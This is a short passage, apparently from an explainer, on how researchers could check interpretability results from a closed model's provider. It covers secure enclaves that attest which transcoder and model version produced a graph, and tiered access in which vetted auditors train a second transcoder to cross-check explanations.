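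Secure enclaves address the problem of trusting the server. An enclave is a protected part of a computer that runs agreed code and produces a signed record of what it ran, while hiding the data from the machine's owner. A researcher could use one to confirm that a graph came from the registered transcoder and a particular version of the model, without seeing either. Charnock and colleagues caution that current tools of this kind need to become more efficient for large computations, and that enclaves still require all parties to be online at once. An enclave also doesn't stop the results from leaking information about the weights, because an edge computed in an enclave reveals just as much about them as any other.

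A provider could also give different people different levels of access. Most researchers would get graphs and steering from the provider's transcoder, while a few vetted auditors would run their own code alongside the model and train a second transcoder. The auditors could check whether both transcoders lead to the same explanation of an answer, and whether interventions on the original model support that explanation. They couldn't expect the features to match one to one, since even two training runs with the same settings produce different features. The other researchers would then have to trust the auditors, but they would no longer be relying on the provider alone.
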